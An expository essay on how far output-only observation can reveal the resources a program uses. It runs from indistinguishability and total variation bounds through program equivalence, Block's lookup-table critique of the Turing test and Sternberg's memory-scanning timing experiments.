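# What outputs reveal about the resources a program uses

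## What an output-only interface can and cannot show

Computer programs that give the same answers can do very different amounts of work to reach them. For example, two programs might both compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One adds the numbers one at a time in a loop, which takes about a million additions when n is 1,000,000. The other applies the formula n(n+1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving however large n is. Both return 500,000,500,000 when n is 1,000,000, and they return the same sum as each other for every other n. This makes them *input-output equivalent*, meaning that for every input they return the same output or, if they use randomness, the same distribution of outputs.

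Programs can differ in *resource use*, meaning the steps, time, memory, energy, hardware or hidden intermediate text that a run consumes. People outside a system often need to know about these resources. A customer may pay for work they cannot see, and a buyer may want to know whether an expensive machine does anything that a cheap one does not. An *output-only observer* is an outsider who can choose inputs and read outputs but cannot see a clock, a meter, the code or the hardware.

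People often use "the program" to mean several different things at once. The function is the pairing of inputs with outputs: 1 with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 6, and so on. An algorithm is a method for computing the function, such as adding the terms in turn. A program is a method written in a particular language, so the summing loop looks different in Python and in C. The *platform* is the machine or software layer that runs the program. Even the program's text does not determine the resources it uses, because some compilers (the software that translates source code into machine instructions) recognise a summing loop and replace it with the formula, which can reduce a million additions to a handful of operations.

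### Same record, same verdict

Suppose an observer wants to find out whether a box contains the loop or the formula. The observer types in a number, reads the reply, types in another, and eventually gives a verdict. The observer's only evidence is the record, the list of inputs chosen and outputs received.

The same observer questions each box, choosing every input by a rule that depends only on the record so far. Both records start empty, so the first input is the same for each box. The programs are input-output equivalent, so they return the same output and the records still match. The rule then gives the same next input, which brings the same next output, and the records continue to match for as long as the questioning lasts. A verdict that depends only on the record must therefore be the same for both boxes. If the verdict is "loop", the observer is right about one box and wrong about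 the other.

An observer cannot tell the two boxes apart by basing each query on earlier answers, because those answers are the same for both boxes and so lead to the same next query. This holds for any number of queries. Tossing coins does not help either, because the two records are identical for any given sequence of tosses, so each verdict has the same probability for both boxes. If the programs remember earlier queries, they must be equivalent on whole sequences of inputs and not just on single ones, but the reasoning is the same.

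Cryptographers use the same idea as a definition. *Device-independent quantum key distribution* (2010) describes a game in which a "distinguisher" receives one of two systems at random and has to guess which. The distinguisher's best possible advantage measures the distance between the systems, and two systems at distance zero count as the same system. *Towards the Impossibility of Non-Signalling Privacy Amplification from Time-Like Ordering Constraints* (2012) states explicitly that the distinguisher may choose later inputs based on earlier outputs. Treating systems at distance zero as the same makes sense in cryptography, where the concern is what an adversary can learn through the interface. But it ignores differences in how many steps the systems take, which matter to someone who pays for each step.

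The argument fails if the observer can time the boxes. To compute the sum up to a trillion, the loop needs nearly 17 minutes at a billion additions a second, while the formula needs almost no time. Duration is a *side channel*, a measurable effect of a computation that is not part of its official output.

A *lower bound* is a proof or assumption that no method can do a task with less than a stated amount of a resource. An observer who has one can infer from a correct answer that somebody used at least that much (though Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some functions have no fastest program). But the inference applies equally to every program that returns the same answer. Outputs cannot show that a program used *at most* some amount, because any program could be changed to count down from a billion before doing the same job, and its outputs would be the same.

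### When the outputs are random

Many systems return different outputs when an input is repeated, so comparing them requires comparing their output distributions. The usual measure is total variation distance, which Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) define in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If one program answers "yes" 70% of the time, another answers "yes" 69% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no", the distance is 0.01.

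Suppose the distance between two programs' outputs is at most d on any query, and an observer makes N queries, each answered with fresh randomness. Then the observer's chance of flagging one program as suspect differs from the chance of flagging the other by at most N times d.

The proof relies on an equivalent description of total variation distance, which *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018) uses. The two programs' outputs can be generated in pairs, each output with its correct distribution, so that the members of a pair disagree with probability at most d. If this is done for all N queries, the two records differ only if at least one pair disagrees, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, or N times d. The observer reaches the same verdict whenever the records agree. The same reasoning covers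 an observer who chooses each question based on earlier answers. Until the first disagreement, both programs receive the same next question, so the pairing can continue, and each new question adds at most d to the total.

With d = 0.001 and N = 100, the ceiling is 0.1. A test's *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference, can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points. For example, a test that wrongly flags the genuine program 5% of the time flags a substitute at most 15% of the time. Avital and colleagues also give the best possible success rate for an observer who knows both distributions and starts from even odds. It is (1 + distance)/2, where the distance is between the full records. In this example it is at most 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

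How close an observer can get to the ceiling depends on how the two programs' outputs differ, as the constructions in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) show. Detection is easier when the genuine program never returns a certain output and the substitute returns it once in a thousand queries. Seeing that output once identifies the substitute, and the chance of seeing it in 100 queries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. Detection is harder when one program answers "yes" 50.05% of the time and the other 49.95%. No single answer is conclusive, and Kontorovich's bound for symmetric pairs like this one is the square root of N, times d. For 100 queries that is 0.01, so even the best observer is right at most 50.5% of the time.

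| Queries, with d = 0.001 | General ceiling (N times d, at most 1) | Separation from one rare output | Ceiling for the near-even "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1 | over 0.999 | 0.1 |

Repeating a query helps when the distance is small but not zero. If the distance is d on a query that the observer can repeat N times, a bound in Avital and colleagues implies that the distance between full records is at least 1 − exp(−Nd²/2). With d = 0.001, ten million repetitions bring it above 0.99, whatever form the difference takes. If d is exactly zero, repeating the query reveals no difference, however large N is.

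A successful test of this kind shows only that the two boxes have different output distributions. To infer that the suspect box also used a smaller machine or less memory, we need some reason to connect the difference in outputs to a difference in resources.

### Two gaps

Finitely many tests do not establish which function a system computes. The mathematician Edward Moore proved a version of this in 1956, and *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) gives the idea of the proof. For any finite list of observed inputs and outputs, one can always construct larger machines that would have produced the same list but behave differently on other inputs. For example, a third summing program might return n(n+1)/2 for every n except 48,611,207, where it returns 0, and a tester who never tries that number will pass the program.

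Testing can still establish some things despite Moore's result. If a program takes a single byte as input and the tester knows that it keeps no memory between queries, 256 tests, one for each possible input, determine its function. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) points out that a finite set of observations can also put a lower bound on the number of internal states a machine has, though never an upper one. Suppose a deterministic box takes in any string of 20 binary digits and then repeats it back. The box must have at least 2²⁰ possible states when the string ends, a little over a million, because otherwise two different strings would lead to the same reply. But that minimum follows from the function, so every equivalent program meets it, and a box with a thousand times more memory sitting idle would pass the same test.

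The other gap is between the function and the program that computes it. Even with a guarantee that the box returns n(n+1)/2 for every n, an observer cannot tell whether it contains the loop or the formula. More tests narrow the gap between a record of outputs and a function, and background assumptions can sometimes close it. Neither shows which program computes the function, and resource use depends on the program.

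*How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) discusses how anyone could recognise a machine more powerful than every ordinary computer. It notes that even determining whether a black box works in polynomial time and space is far from trivial. (A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) An observer who sees only outputs cannot confirm that a program runs in polynomial time, because a programmer can always add enough wasted steps to make an equivalent program that takes exponentially long.

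### How much sameness is enough

If two programs can match in their outputs and differ in everything else, it is fair to ask what people mean when they call two programs equivalent. They mean several things. Gurevich and Huggins, in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, list four, from the loosest to the strictest:

- The programs produce the same output on the same input.
- They do so, and they have the same time complexity, meaning that their running times grow in the same way as inputs get larger.
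- They do so, and they take precisely the same amount of time.
- No observer of the execution can detect any difference.

An observer who sees only outputs can test only whether two programs produce the same outputs. Psychologists call this weak equivalence, and use "strong equivalence" when the processes match too. The strictest notion of equivalence is hard to define because it depends on what the observer may look at. Gurevich and Huggins think there are many reasonable notions and that none is best for all purposes.

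Gurevich and Huggins use the example of a ring buffer, a row of N storage slots that hold items and release them in order of arrival. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had written two programs for it, proved that the formulas representing them are equivalent, and concluded that the division of an algorithm into processes is an artefact of how someone writes it down. One program has two processes, a receiver and a sender, each keeping a running count of the items it has handled. The other has N processes, one for each slot, and keeps single bits instead of counts. Gurevich and Huggins prove that the two programs match step by step, so they count as equivalent even if equivalence requires exactly equal time.

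The two programs are still not interchangeable. The two-process program keeps running counts, which grow without limit and will eventually overflow a small memory. The N-process program keeps single bits, which never overflow, but it uses 2N shared memory locations where the two-process program uses N + 2. With 100 slots, that is 200 locations against 102. Timing the programs would not distinguish them, and which one suits a platform better depends on whether counter size or the number of shared locations matters more there.

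Programming language theorists mostly use *contextual equivalence*, which Morris introduced in 1968. Two pieces of program are contextually equivalent if either can replace the other inside any larger program without changing whether that program finishes. The larger program, called the context, is like the output-only observer because it can use the piece but has no access to what is inside it.

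An obvious way to include running time in this definition is to require that the larger program finish in the same number of steps whichever piece it contains. Accattoli, Lancelot and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interaction Equivalence* why counting every step is too strict. Evaluation rewrites an expression one step at a time, and rewriting 2 + 3 as 5 takes one step. A larger program that contains 2 + 3 therefore needs one more step than the same program with 5 in its place. Under the strict count, a program is not equivalent to its own partly evaluated form. This is a serious drawback because it rules out the usual practice of replacing an expression with its value wherever it appears.

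Accattoli and colleagues solve this by counting only some of the steps. They work in the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function and each step applies a function to an argument. They colour the piece under study black and its context white, and count a step only when the function and the application have different colours. Two pieces are *interaction equivalent* if, in every context, either both finish after the same number of counted steps or neither finishes. They prove that evaluating a piece always gives an equivalent piece, so expressions can again be safely replaced by their values. Interaction equivalence still distinguishes some pieces that give the same results, such as a function x and a wrapper that passes its argument to x, because the wrapper needs an extra exchange with its context.

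This repair is elegant, but it doesn't distinguish the loop that performs a million additions from the formula. Given the input 1,000,000, both evaluate to the same number, and any two programs with a common evaluated form are interaction equivalent, however long each takes to evaluate. The definition deliberately counts only interactions across a program's boundary, not the work done inside it.

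Niu, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *A cost-aware logical framework*, instead keep the full count but isolate it from the results. Their framework, calf, is a programming language in which one can also state and prove theorems about programs. A programmer records resource use with an instruction, step, that adds a given number of units to the count and then continues the program. Niu and colleagues give two example programs that return whatever natural number they receive. One returns the number immediately and uses 0 units. The other takes the number apart and rebuilds it by recursion, using one unit for each recursive call, so it uses n units on an input of n. Both counts are theorems of calf.

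The framework also has a behavioural mode in which step does nothing. In that mode, Niu and colleagues prove that the two programs are equal, and that insertion sort and merge sort, two standard ways to sort a list, are equal too. Outside that mode, the sorting programs remain unequal because they make different numbers of comparisons. *A metalanguage for cost-aware denotational semantics* (2022), a follow-up, gives a simpler picture in which a result is a pair of a cost and a value, and the behavioural part is what remains after dropping the cost.

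A *noninterference* theorem builds on this. If a function f in calf takes a computation and returns a purely behavioural result, it gives the same result for a computation e and for e with an extra charge of c units, for any c. A companion theorem shows that any function that takes only cost information and returns a behavioural result is constant. If we treat f as an observer, this is the earlier argument about records and verdicts, now with a computer-checked proof that covers every observer that can be written in calf.

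The guarantee comes from how Niu and colleagues built their language, and they mention an earlier language that lacks it. In the earlier language, a computation is a pair of its resource use and its value, and both are visible to programs, so a program can read the resource use of its input and choose its output accordingly. Real platforms are often more like the earlier language, since a program that can call a clock can return a result that depends on timing.

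### What the code leaves open

Having the code helps a great deal, since anyone who can read the two summing programs can see which one has the loop. But no general procedure can decide from a program's code how its running time grows. Gajser (2013) proves this for constant, polynomial and exponential time in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

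No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it runs in polynomial time. The proof uses the halting problem. No procedure can decide, for every machine H, whether H ever stops when it starts with a blank input. Given H, we can build a new machine that, on an input of length n, simulates n + 1 steps of H, using its own input to keep count. If H has not stopped by then, the new machine stops. If H has stopped, the new machine loops forever. So if H runs forever, the new machine always finishes in n + 1 steps, which is polynomial. If H eventually stops, the new machine never finishes on any input that is long enough, so it has no time limit. A procedure that could recognise polynomial-time programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

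Rice's theorem establishes that no procedure decides any non-trivial property of what programs compute. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* states it as a result about the set of inputs that a machine accepts. Machines that accept the same set can take very different times to do so, so undecidability results about running time need a separate proof. Emanuele Viola's proof, posted in answer to the question *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, shows that even for programs guaranteed to run in polynomial time, no procedure decides whether the running time grows no faster than a given power of the input's length.

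These results concern a single procedure for all programs, and it is often still possible to bound or measure the resources a particular program uses. Niu and colleagues used calf to prove bounds on the cost of Euclid's algorithm and merge sort. Gajser shows that a procedure can check whether a single-tape Turing machine runs within an explicit limit of the form Cn + D. An investigator with the code can also run it on an input of interest and count the steps, provided that it stops.

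Reading two programs' code also does not settle whether they use the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore had asked for a formal definition that would group programs by algorithm, so that versions of one algorithm in different languages would count as the same, but different methods of computing one function would not. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no precise definition can do this in general.

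Their leading example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid used repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks give a version that uses division. For the numbers 1,000,000 and 1, the division version finishes in one step and the subtraction version makes 999,999 subtractions, a difference as large as the one between the summing loop and the formula. Yet most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. And on a simple Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can end up as the same program.

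Whether two programs count as the same algorithm can also depend on one's purpose. Suppose one program computes g, another computes f, and someone wants f(g(x)). They can compute g(x) in full, store it and run f on it, or they can recompute each character of g(x) whenever f needs it, without storing g(x). In an example from Blass and colleagues, storing takes time and memory proportional to the length of the input. Recomputing takes memory proportional only to the logarithm of that length, but time proportional to the square of the length. Both methods give the same output, but someone short of memory will regard them as different algorithms, while someone with memory to spare may regard the choice as an implementation detail.

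Small changes can also add up. Quicksort, another sorting method, begins by choosing one element of the list as a pivot. A common variant uses the median of three elements, and few people would call that a new algorithm, or call it one if three became five or seven. If the number keeps growing until the pivot is the median of the whole list, choosing it is practically as hard as the sorting it was meant to help with. Each program in the series seems to use the same algorithm as its neighbour, but the first and last seem to use different ones, a pattern that no equivalence relation can have.

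This argument rests on examples and leaves room for definitions that serve a narrow purpose. Blass and colleagues expect different purposes to yield different definitions, but resource use is easier to define. Once the program, platform, input and unit of measurement are fixed, the number of steps or bytes in a given run is a definite quantity, even if people disagree about what to call the algorithm.

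## A lookup table that passes a conversation test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to say which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In what people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell the machine from a human. Typing hides voices and faces, so the interrogator has to judge the players by what they write.

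Turing did not offer the game as a definition of thinking. He accepted that a machine might think in its own way and play badly, but said that this need not trouble us if a machine plays well. He addressed the worry that a machine might recite lines without understanding them by comparing the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet, and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Such questions expose a student who has only memorised the sonnet, because nobody memorises an answer to every question about it.

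In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores an answer to every question. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail and used it to draw a conclusion about minds.

### How the machine works

Block first limits the conversation to, say, an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers goes through all of them and records those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might base them on how one person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

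Running the machine takes no further ingenuity. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the interrogator might type at each point. This version stores each shared opening only once, and it follows the branch that matches the latest message instead of searching the whole list at every turn.

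A clever question will not expose the machine. A commenter using the name NedBlock stressed in 2010 that the programmers prepare a response to every sequence of letters and spaces a judge could type. Some of those sequences describe a laser, and others describe similar devices that the laws of physics rule out. The programmers can list the questions mechanically but may not be able to answer them that way. They don't need to know every correct answer, though, because the machine only has to reply as some intelligent person would. If a judge explained a correct physical theory that the programmers had never heard of and asked what it predicts, Aunt Bertha could sensibly say that she knows nothing about physics.

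Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that whatever intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The argument has three premises:

- Such a machine is logically possible.
- It can reply sensibly to anything a judge types within the time limit.
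- It is not intelligent.

If all three are true, the capacity for sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence. Block defends a view he calls *psychologism*, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. If the table gave the same replies as a person to anything said during the hour, no questioning in that hour could tell them apart, but on Block's view only the person would be intelligent.

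Under psychologism, a being can be intelligent even if its mind works differently from a human's. Block imagines Martians whose minds work very differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He excludes the table because its processing lacks "richness", though he admits he cannot say much about what richness is.

### The size of the table

The table needs a huge number of entries even to answer one short message. Suppose the judge types exactly 100 characters, each of them one of the 26 letters or a space. There are 27¹⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 10¹⁴³, and the table needs an entry for each. The machine can use the message itself, encoded in 476 binary digits, as an address and fetch the reply stored there in one retrieval, however hard the question is.

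The table would need an impossible amount of memory. One estimate from physics is that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. Even if each reply were a single bit, the table would need 10²³ times as much. It saves time on each answer by using more storage, and each extra character in the message multiplies the storage by 27.

Programmers make the same trade on a small scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008; GLUT stands for "giant lookup table") gives the example of multiplying two whole numbers between 1 and 100. A program can multiply them each time, or it can compute all 10,000 products once and look them up. The table makes sense if there are few products and the program will need them often.

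A lookup table needs far more entries for conversations than for single messages, because a sensible reply can depend on everything said before it. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) restricts the judge mostly to a list of 10,000 common words and still counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn. The table below gives his estimate for a whole conversation, along with two other estimates.

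| Source | Conversation covered | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 20 remarks of ten words, from an 850-word vocabulary | 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries |
| Block | 100 sentences of 20 words | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings |
| McDermott | 50 exchanges, with at most 85 words in each of the judge's messages | about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes |

These figures are rough. Block calls part of his own estimate utterly arbitrary, and McDermott's total is inexact, since 50 turns with 10³⁶⁷ choices each would give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. No plausible correction would make any of the tables small enough to fit in the universe.

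They are also far larger than the computers Turing had in mind. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator had no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. A table of that size could hold a one-bit reply to every six-character message but not to every seven-character one, so a machine that met Turing's prediction would have to produce its replies some other way.

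Block knew about the size problem but thought it did not matter. His opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He added that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head.

The judge in a typed conversation can also time the replies, so the machine needs realistic delays. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the player pauses for about 30 seconds before adding 34,957 and 70,764 (and gets the sum wrong by 100), and for 15 seconds before choosing a chess move. Response time is usually a side channel, and the judge could use it to detect a table that answered everything instantly. McDermott therefore stores a time with every character of every reply, so that the machine can take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.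 This is easy if the memory is fast enough, because the machine already has the answer and only has to wait.

### Could the table be a mind in another form?

McDermott challenges the premise that the machine is not intelligent. He assumes that a computer program could model everything about a person's mind, except possibly conscious experience. (If no program could, he says, every program that passed the test would be unintelligent, and the table would add nothing to the argument.) Suppose we have such a model of Aunt Bertha. It runs in a loop, reading a message, using its stored beliefs to work out a reply, and then updating those beliefs.

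Compilers often speed up programs by writing out the passes of a loop one after another, and by doing calculations in advance when they already know the inputs. McDermott applies both tricks without any regard for memory:

1. Only finitely many messages can arrive, so he replaces the instruction to read and react with a separate branch for each possible message.
2. Within a branch the message is known, so he runs the model's reaction in advance and keeps only the reply that it prints. If the model makes random choices, he makes those in advance too.
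3. He writes out the next pass of the loop inside every branch and repeats the process until each branch has used up the hour.

For example, the model might begin with a stored belief that its husband is called Herb. By the last step the belief is gone, and "Herb" appears as the reply in every branch where the judge asks for the husband's name. The program is now a list of instructions of the form "if the first message was this and the second was that, print this", which is Block's table. McDermott proves that the steps turn the model into the table without changing what the program would type. He finds no plausible step at which the program stopped being intelligent, so he concludes that if the model has mental states, the table has them too, and that nobody can dismiss the table as obviously mindless.

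The proof is more convincing than the conclusion. McDermott's steps preserve the program's outputs, but Block claims that two systems with the same outputs can differ in intelligence, so assuming that the steps also preserve intelligence comes close to assuming that Block is wrong. The absence of a sharp break doesn't settle the matter either, because the two ends of a series can differ even when no two neighbours seem to, as with the quicksort variants that use ever larger samples to choose a pivot.

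McDermott makes a stronger case against the intuition behind the premise. People who picture the table tend to conclude that the machine understands nothing because they imagine a clerk looking up answers without understanding them, but the clerk is only one part of the system. McDermott also points out that any computer running for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so we could draw its possible histories as a tree like Block's. If the computer is running a good model of a mind, the tree describes that model at work, and being able to draw it doesn't show that the processing is trivial.

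### What filled the table

McDermott's second step runs the model of Aunt Bertha on every conversation it could have. The table answers quickly because the model has already computed the replies, in an astronomical number of runs. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher concerned with consciousness rather than intelligence, bases his reply on this earlier computation.

Yudkowsky argues that almost all tables of the required size contain gibberish, so we should ask how anyone got one that talks like a person. The obvious answer is that someone computed the entries from a detailed description of a human brain. In that case a conscious process produced the words, and the table only passes them on, as a mobile phone passes on a caller's words. If someone instead generated tables at random and picked one that sounded human, the consciousness was probably in whatever did the picking. Yudkowsky allows that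 someone might draw the right table by pure luck, but he thinks that table would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

Yudkowsky therefore accepts that the table itself has no mind, but he rejects the assumption that a mind responsible for the conversation must be inside the box. He considers fluent talk about consciousness good evidence of a conscious process somewhere in its history, perhaps far away and long ago. Similarly, a lower bound shows that somebody did the work, but not where or when.

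Block agrees that the machine's cleverness comes from its programmers. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, except that the judge's questions never reach the people who wrote the answers. But he calls it unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because of its origin. He says in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, for the same reason.

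McDermott thinks that how the table was filled could disqualify it. If actors imagined every conversation in advance, he argues, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay, and the machine should not be allowed to compete. He therefore needs a mechanical procedure for filling the table.

### What a limit on size can show

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), grants Block's logical point that a lookup table could pass the test, so passing does not strictly entail intelligence. But he argues that this gives us little reason to doubt a real machine that passes, because a table large enough to pass would not fit in the universe.

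Under Shieber's version of the test, a machine counts as intelligent only if it can converse sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already urged a similar condition on Block, who replied that a condition on how the machine works is a condition on its internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has conceded psychologism. Shieber answers that a judge can check the condition through conversation, provided there is some limit on how large the machine could be.

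He first infers a general ability from a sample of conversations. Suppose the judge tries k conversations chosen at random, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If it could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability of this result would be less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, including ones that nobody has tried. If it works by memorisation, it needs a stored reply for each of them.

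Shieber calculates how long a text can get before the storage runs out. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each extra character, far less than the 27-fold increase in the earlier calculation, which included gibberish. He allows the machine 10²⁰⁰ bits, more than he calculates the universe would hold if every smallest meaningful volume stored one bit. Doubling reaches that number after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take around 40 seconds to say aloud.

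The limit on length depends only weakly on how much information the universe can hold. The holographic principle, a result in quantum gravity that ties the information in a region to its surface area, gives the lower figure of about 10¹²⁰ bits, which reduces the length to about 400 characters. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the length would rise only to about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of speech. According to Shieber, the holographic limit holds even if matter is infinitely divisible, so it also rules out fitting Block's table in a head.

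The argument assumes that judges choose conversations at random from everything that someone could say in English. Human judges do not, so the error rates are only a guide. It also assumes that the machine's builders cannot predict the questions, because a small table is enough for a judge who sticks to a few expected topics. Shieber points out that a transcript of a successful test proves little to anyone except the judge, since a reader cannot tell whether the questions were arranged in advance. He returned to the subject in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), where he describes a later paper; according to its title, no "memorizing machines" can pass the Turing test.

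Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, discusses the same difference in size in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He considers the idea that a compact program might have a mind when an exponentially large table with the same behaviour does not. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth would then matter to metaphysics as well as to computing, and Aaronson is reluctant to commit himself to this view. Both he and Shieber reject the inference that a machine that passes in practice might be a table because a table could pass in principle. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, reject the same inference on historical grounds. They say that Turing was making a claim about the actual world, which a merely possible machine cannot refute.

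For real machines this seems to me right, and it leaves Block's point about the concept of intelligence untouched.

A size limit can rule out a table for much simpler tasks too. Suppose a box seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string of binary digits, and we know separately that the program inside is a million bits long. If the program is a pure lookup table, it must store a code for every input it answers correctly and for every output, for m entries in total. For the codes to be readable without separators, the code lengths lᵢ of the distinct entries must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. Under this constraint, the total length is smallest when an entry that appears nᵢ times gets a code of log₂(m/nᵢ) bits. The table therefore needs at least Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits, which is m log₂ m if all the entries are different.

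This reaches a million bits when m is about 63,000, so roughly 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. A program that adds the zeros stays the same length however many strings we test. To make this inference, we also need to know the program's length, which we must get from outside the interface.

The bound applies only to programs that store every pair. A program could reduce a whole number to its last digit, then look up that digit in a table with ten rows. It would answer correctly for infinitely many inputs, and it is not obvious whether to call it a table or a calculation. Counting different outputs instead of different inputs gives a safer bound for programs that finish with a lookup, but this bound is weak when outputs repeat. Most real programs mix lookup with calculation, and one could describe a calculation as a very compressed table.

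Ruling out a table also leaves many other programs, including some that reach the right answers by an unexpected method. Block describes one that holds a conversation by simulating your body. It starts with the position and velocity of every particle and calculates how they all move, including those in your typing fingers, so it types what you would type. It could do this for a decade without needing a larger memory, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks this machine is arguably not intelligent either, though he admits his case is incomplete. If he is right, a judge who has ruled out the table still doesn't know whether the machine thinks.

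## Searching memory one item at a time or all at once

Psychologists usually can't observe memory directly. Suppose someone memorises the digits 3, 8 and 5, then sees an 8 and has to say whether it was on the list. They might compare the 8 with the remembered digits one after another (a *serial* search) or with all three at once (a *parallel* search). Both searches give "yes" for 8 and "no" for 9, so an observer who records only the answers can't tell which one the person used, however many lists they test.

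In the 1960s, the psychologist Saul Sternberg timed people's answers in the task to find out how the delay grows as the list gets longer. The answer itself is only a yes or a no, so the delay is a side channel.

### Sternberg's experiment

*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) describes two experiments with university students. In one, eight students saw one to six different digits on each trial, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared, and the student pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it had not. Half the test digits had been on the list. Payoffs rewarded speed as long as errors stayed rare, and the students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials.

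The average response time rose in almost a straight line with the length of the list, from about 435 milliseconds for one digit to 625 for six. The line has an intercept of 397.2 milliseconds and a slope of 37.9 milliseconds per digit. Sternberg took the slope as the average time for one comparison. At that rate, people make about 26 comparisons a second, roughly four times as fast as they can silently name digits. The intercept covers everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever.

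In the other experiment, six students kept the same list of one, two or four digits for a long series of trials. The slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit, almost the same as before, although by then the students had used each list about 120 times on average.

A serial search explains the straight line because each extra digit adds one more comparison of the same average length. A parallel search in which all the comparisons start and finish together would give a flat line. Sternberg also considered a parallel search in which the comparisons start together but finish at different times, and the response comes only after the slowest one. The slowest of six comparisons will usually take longer than the slowest of two, so response time would still rise with the length of the list. But if the comparison times are independent, response time can rise only so steeply, and the students' times rose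 more steeply than that.

Sternberg also used the slopes to infer when the search stops. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, a list of s digits would take s comparisons for a "no" but (s + 1)/2 on average for a "yes", so the "yes" line would be half as steep. For lists of two to six digits, the two slopes differed by 3.1 milliseconds, which was within the margin of error. Sternberg concluded that the search is *exhaustive*, meaning it goes through the whole list even after finding a match. This could save time if comparing digits is fast but checking whether a match was found is slow.

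### The same answers and the same procedure

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used experiments like this to work out when a computer model shows how a person does something, and not merely what they do. The model has to be strongly equivalent to the person, matching their procedure as well as their answers. A model that matches only the answers is weakly equivalent.

The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence more exactly. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if their outputs match and their intermediate states correspond one to one, in the same order. One of his examples is a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might be computing (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, or the same formula with the final n replaced by 2n − n. The two formulas give the same output for every n, but the computer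 passes through different states to compute them. The philosopher Owen Flanagan had suggested accepting both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller replies that they make incompatible claims about how the computer reaches its answer.

*Constraining Functional Architecture* (Pylyshyn, 1984) proposes getting evidence about a program's procedure by seeing how its resource use varies with the input. For example, a computer that can fetch a stored symbol by its address takes about the same number of steps however many symbols it stores. If a Turing machine imitates this method on its tape, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of symbols. A single measurement reveals little, because a faster machine can run a longer procedure in less time, so the comparison must use the pattern across at least two inputs. Pylyshyn says that matching this pattern is necessary for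 strong equivalence but not sufficient.

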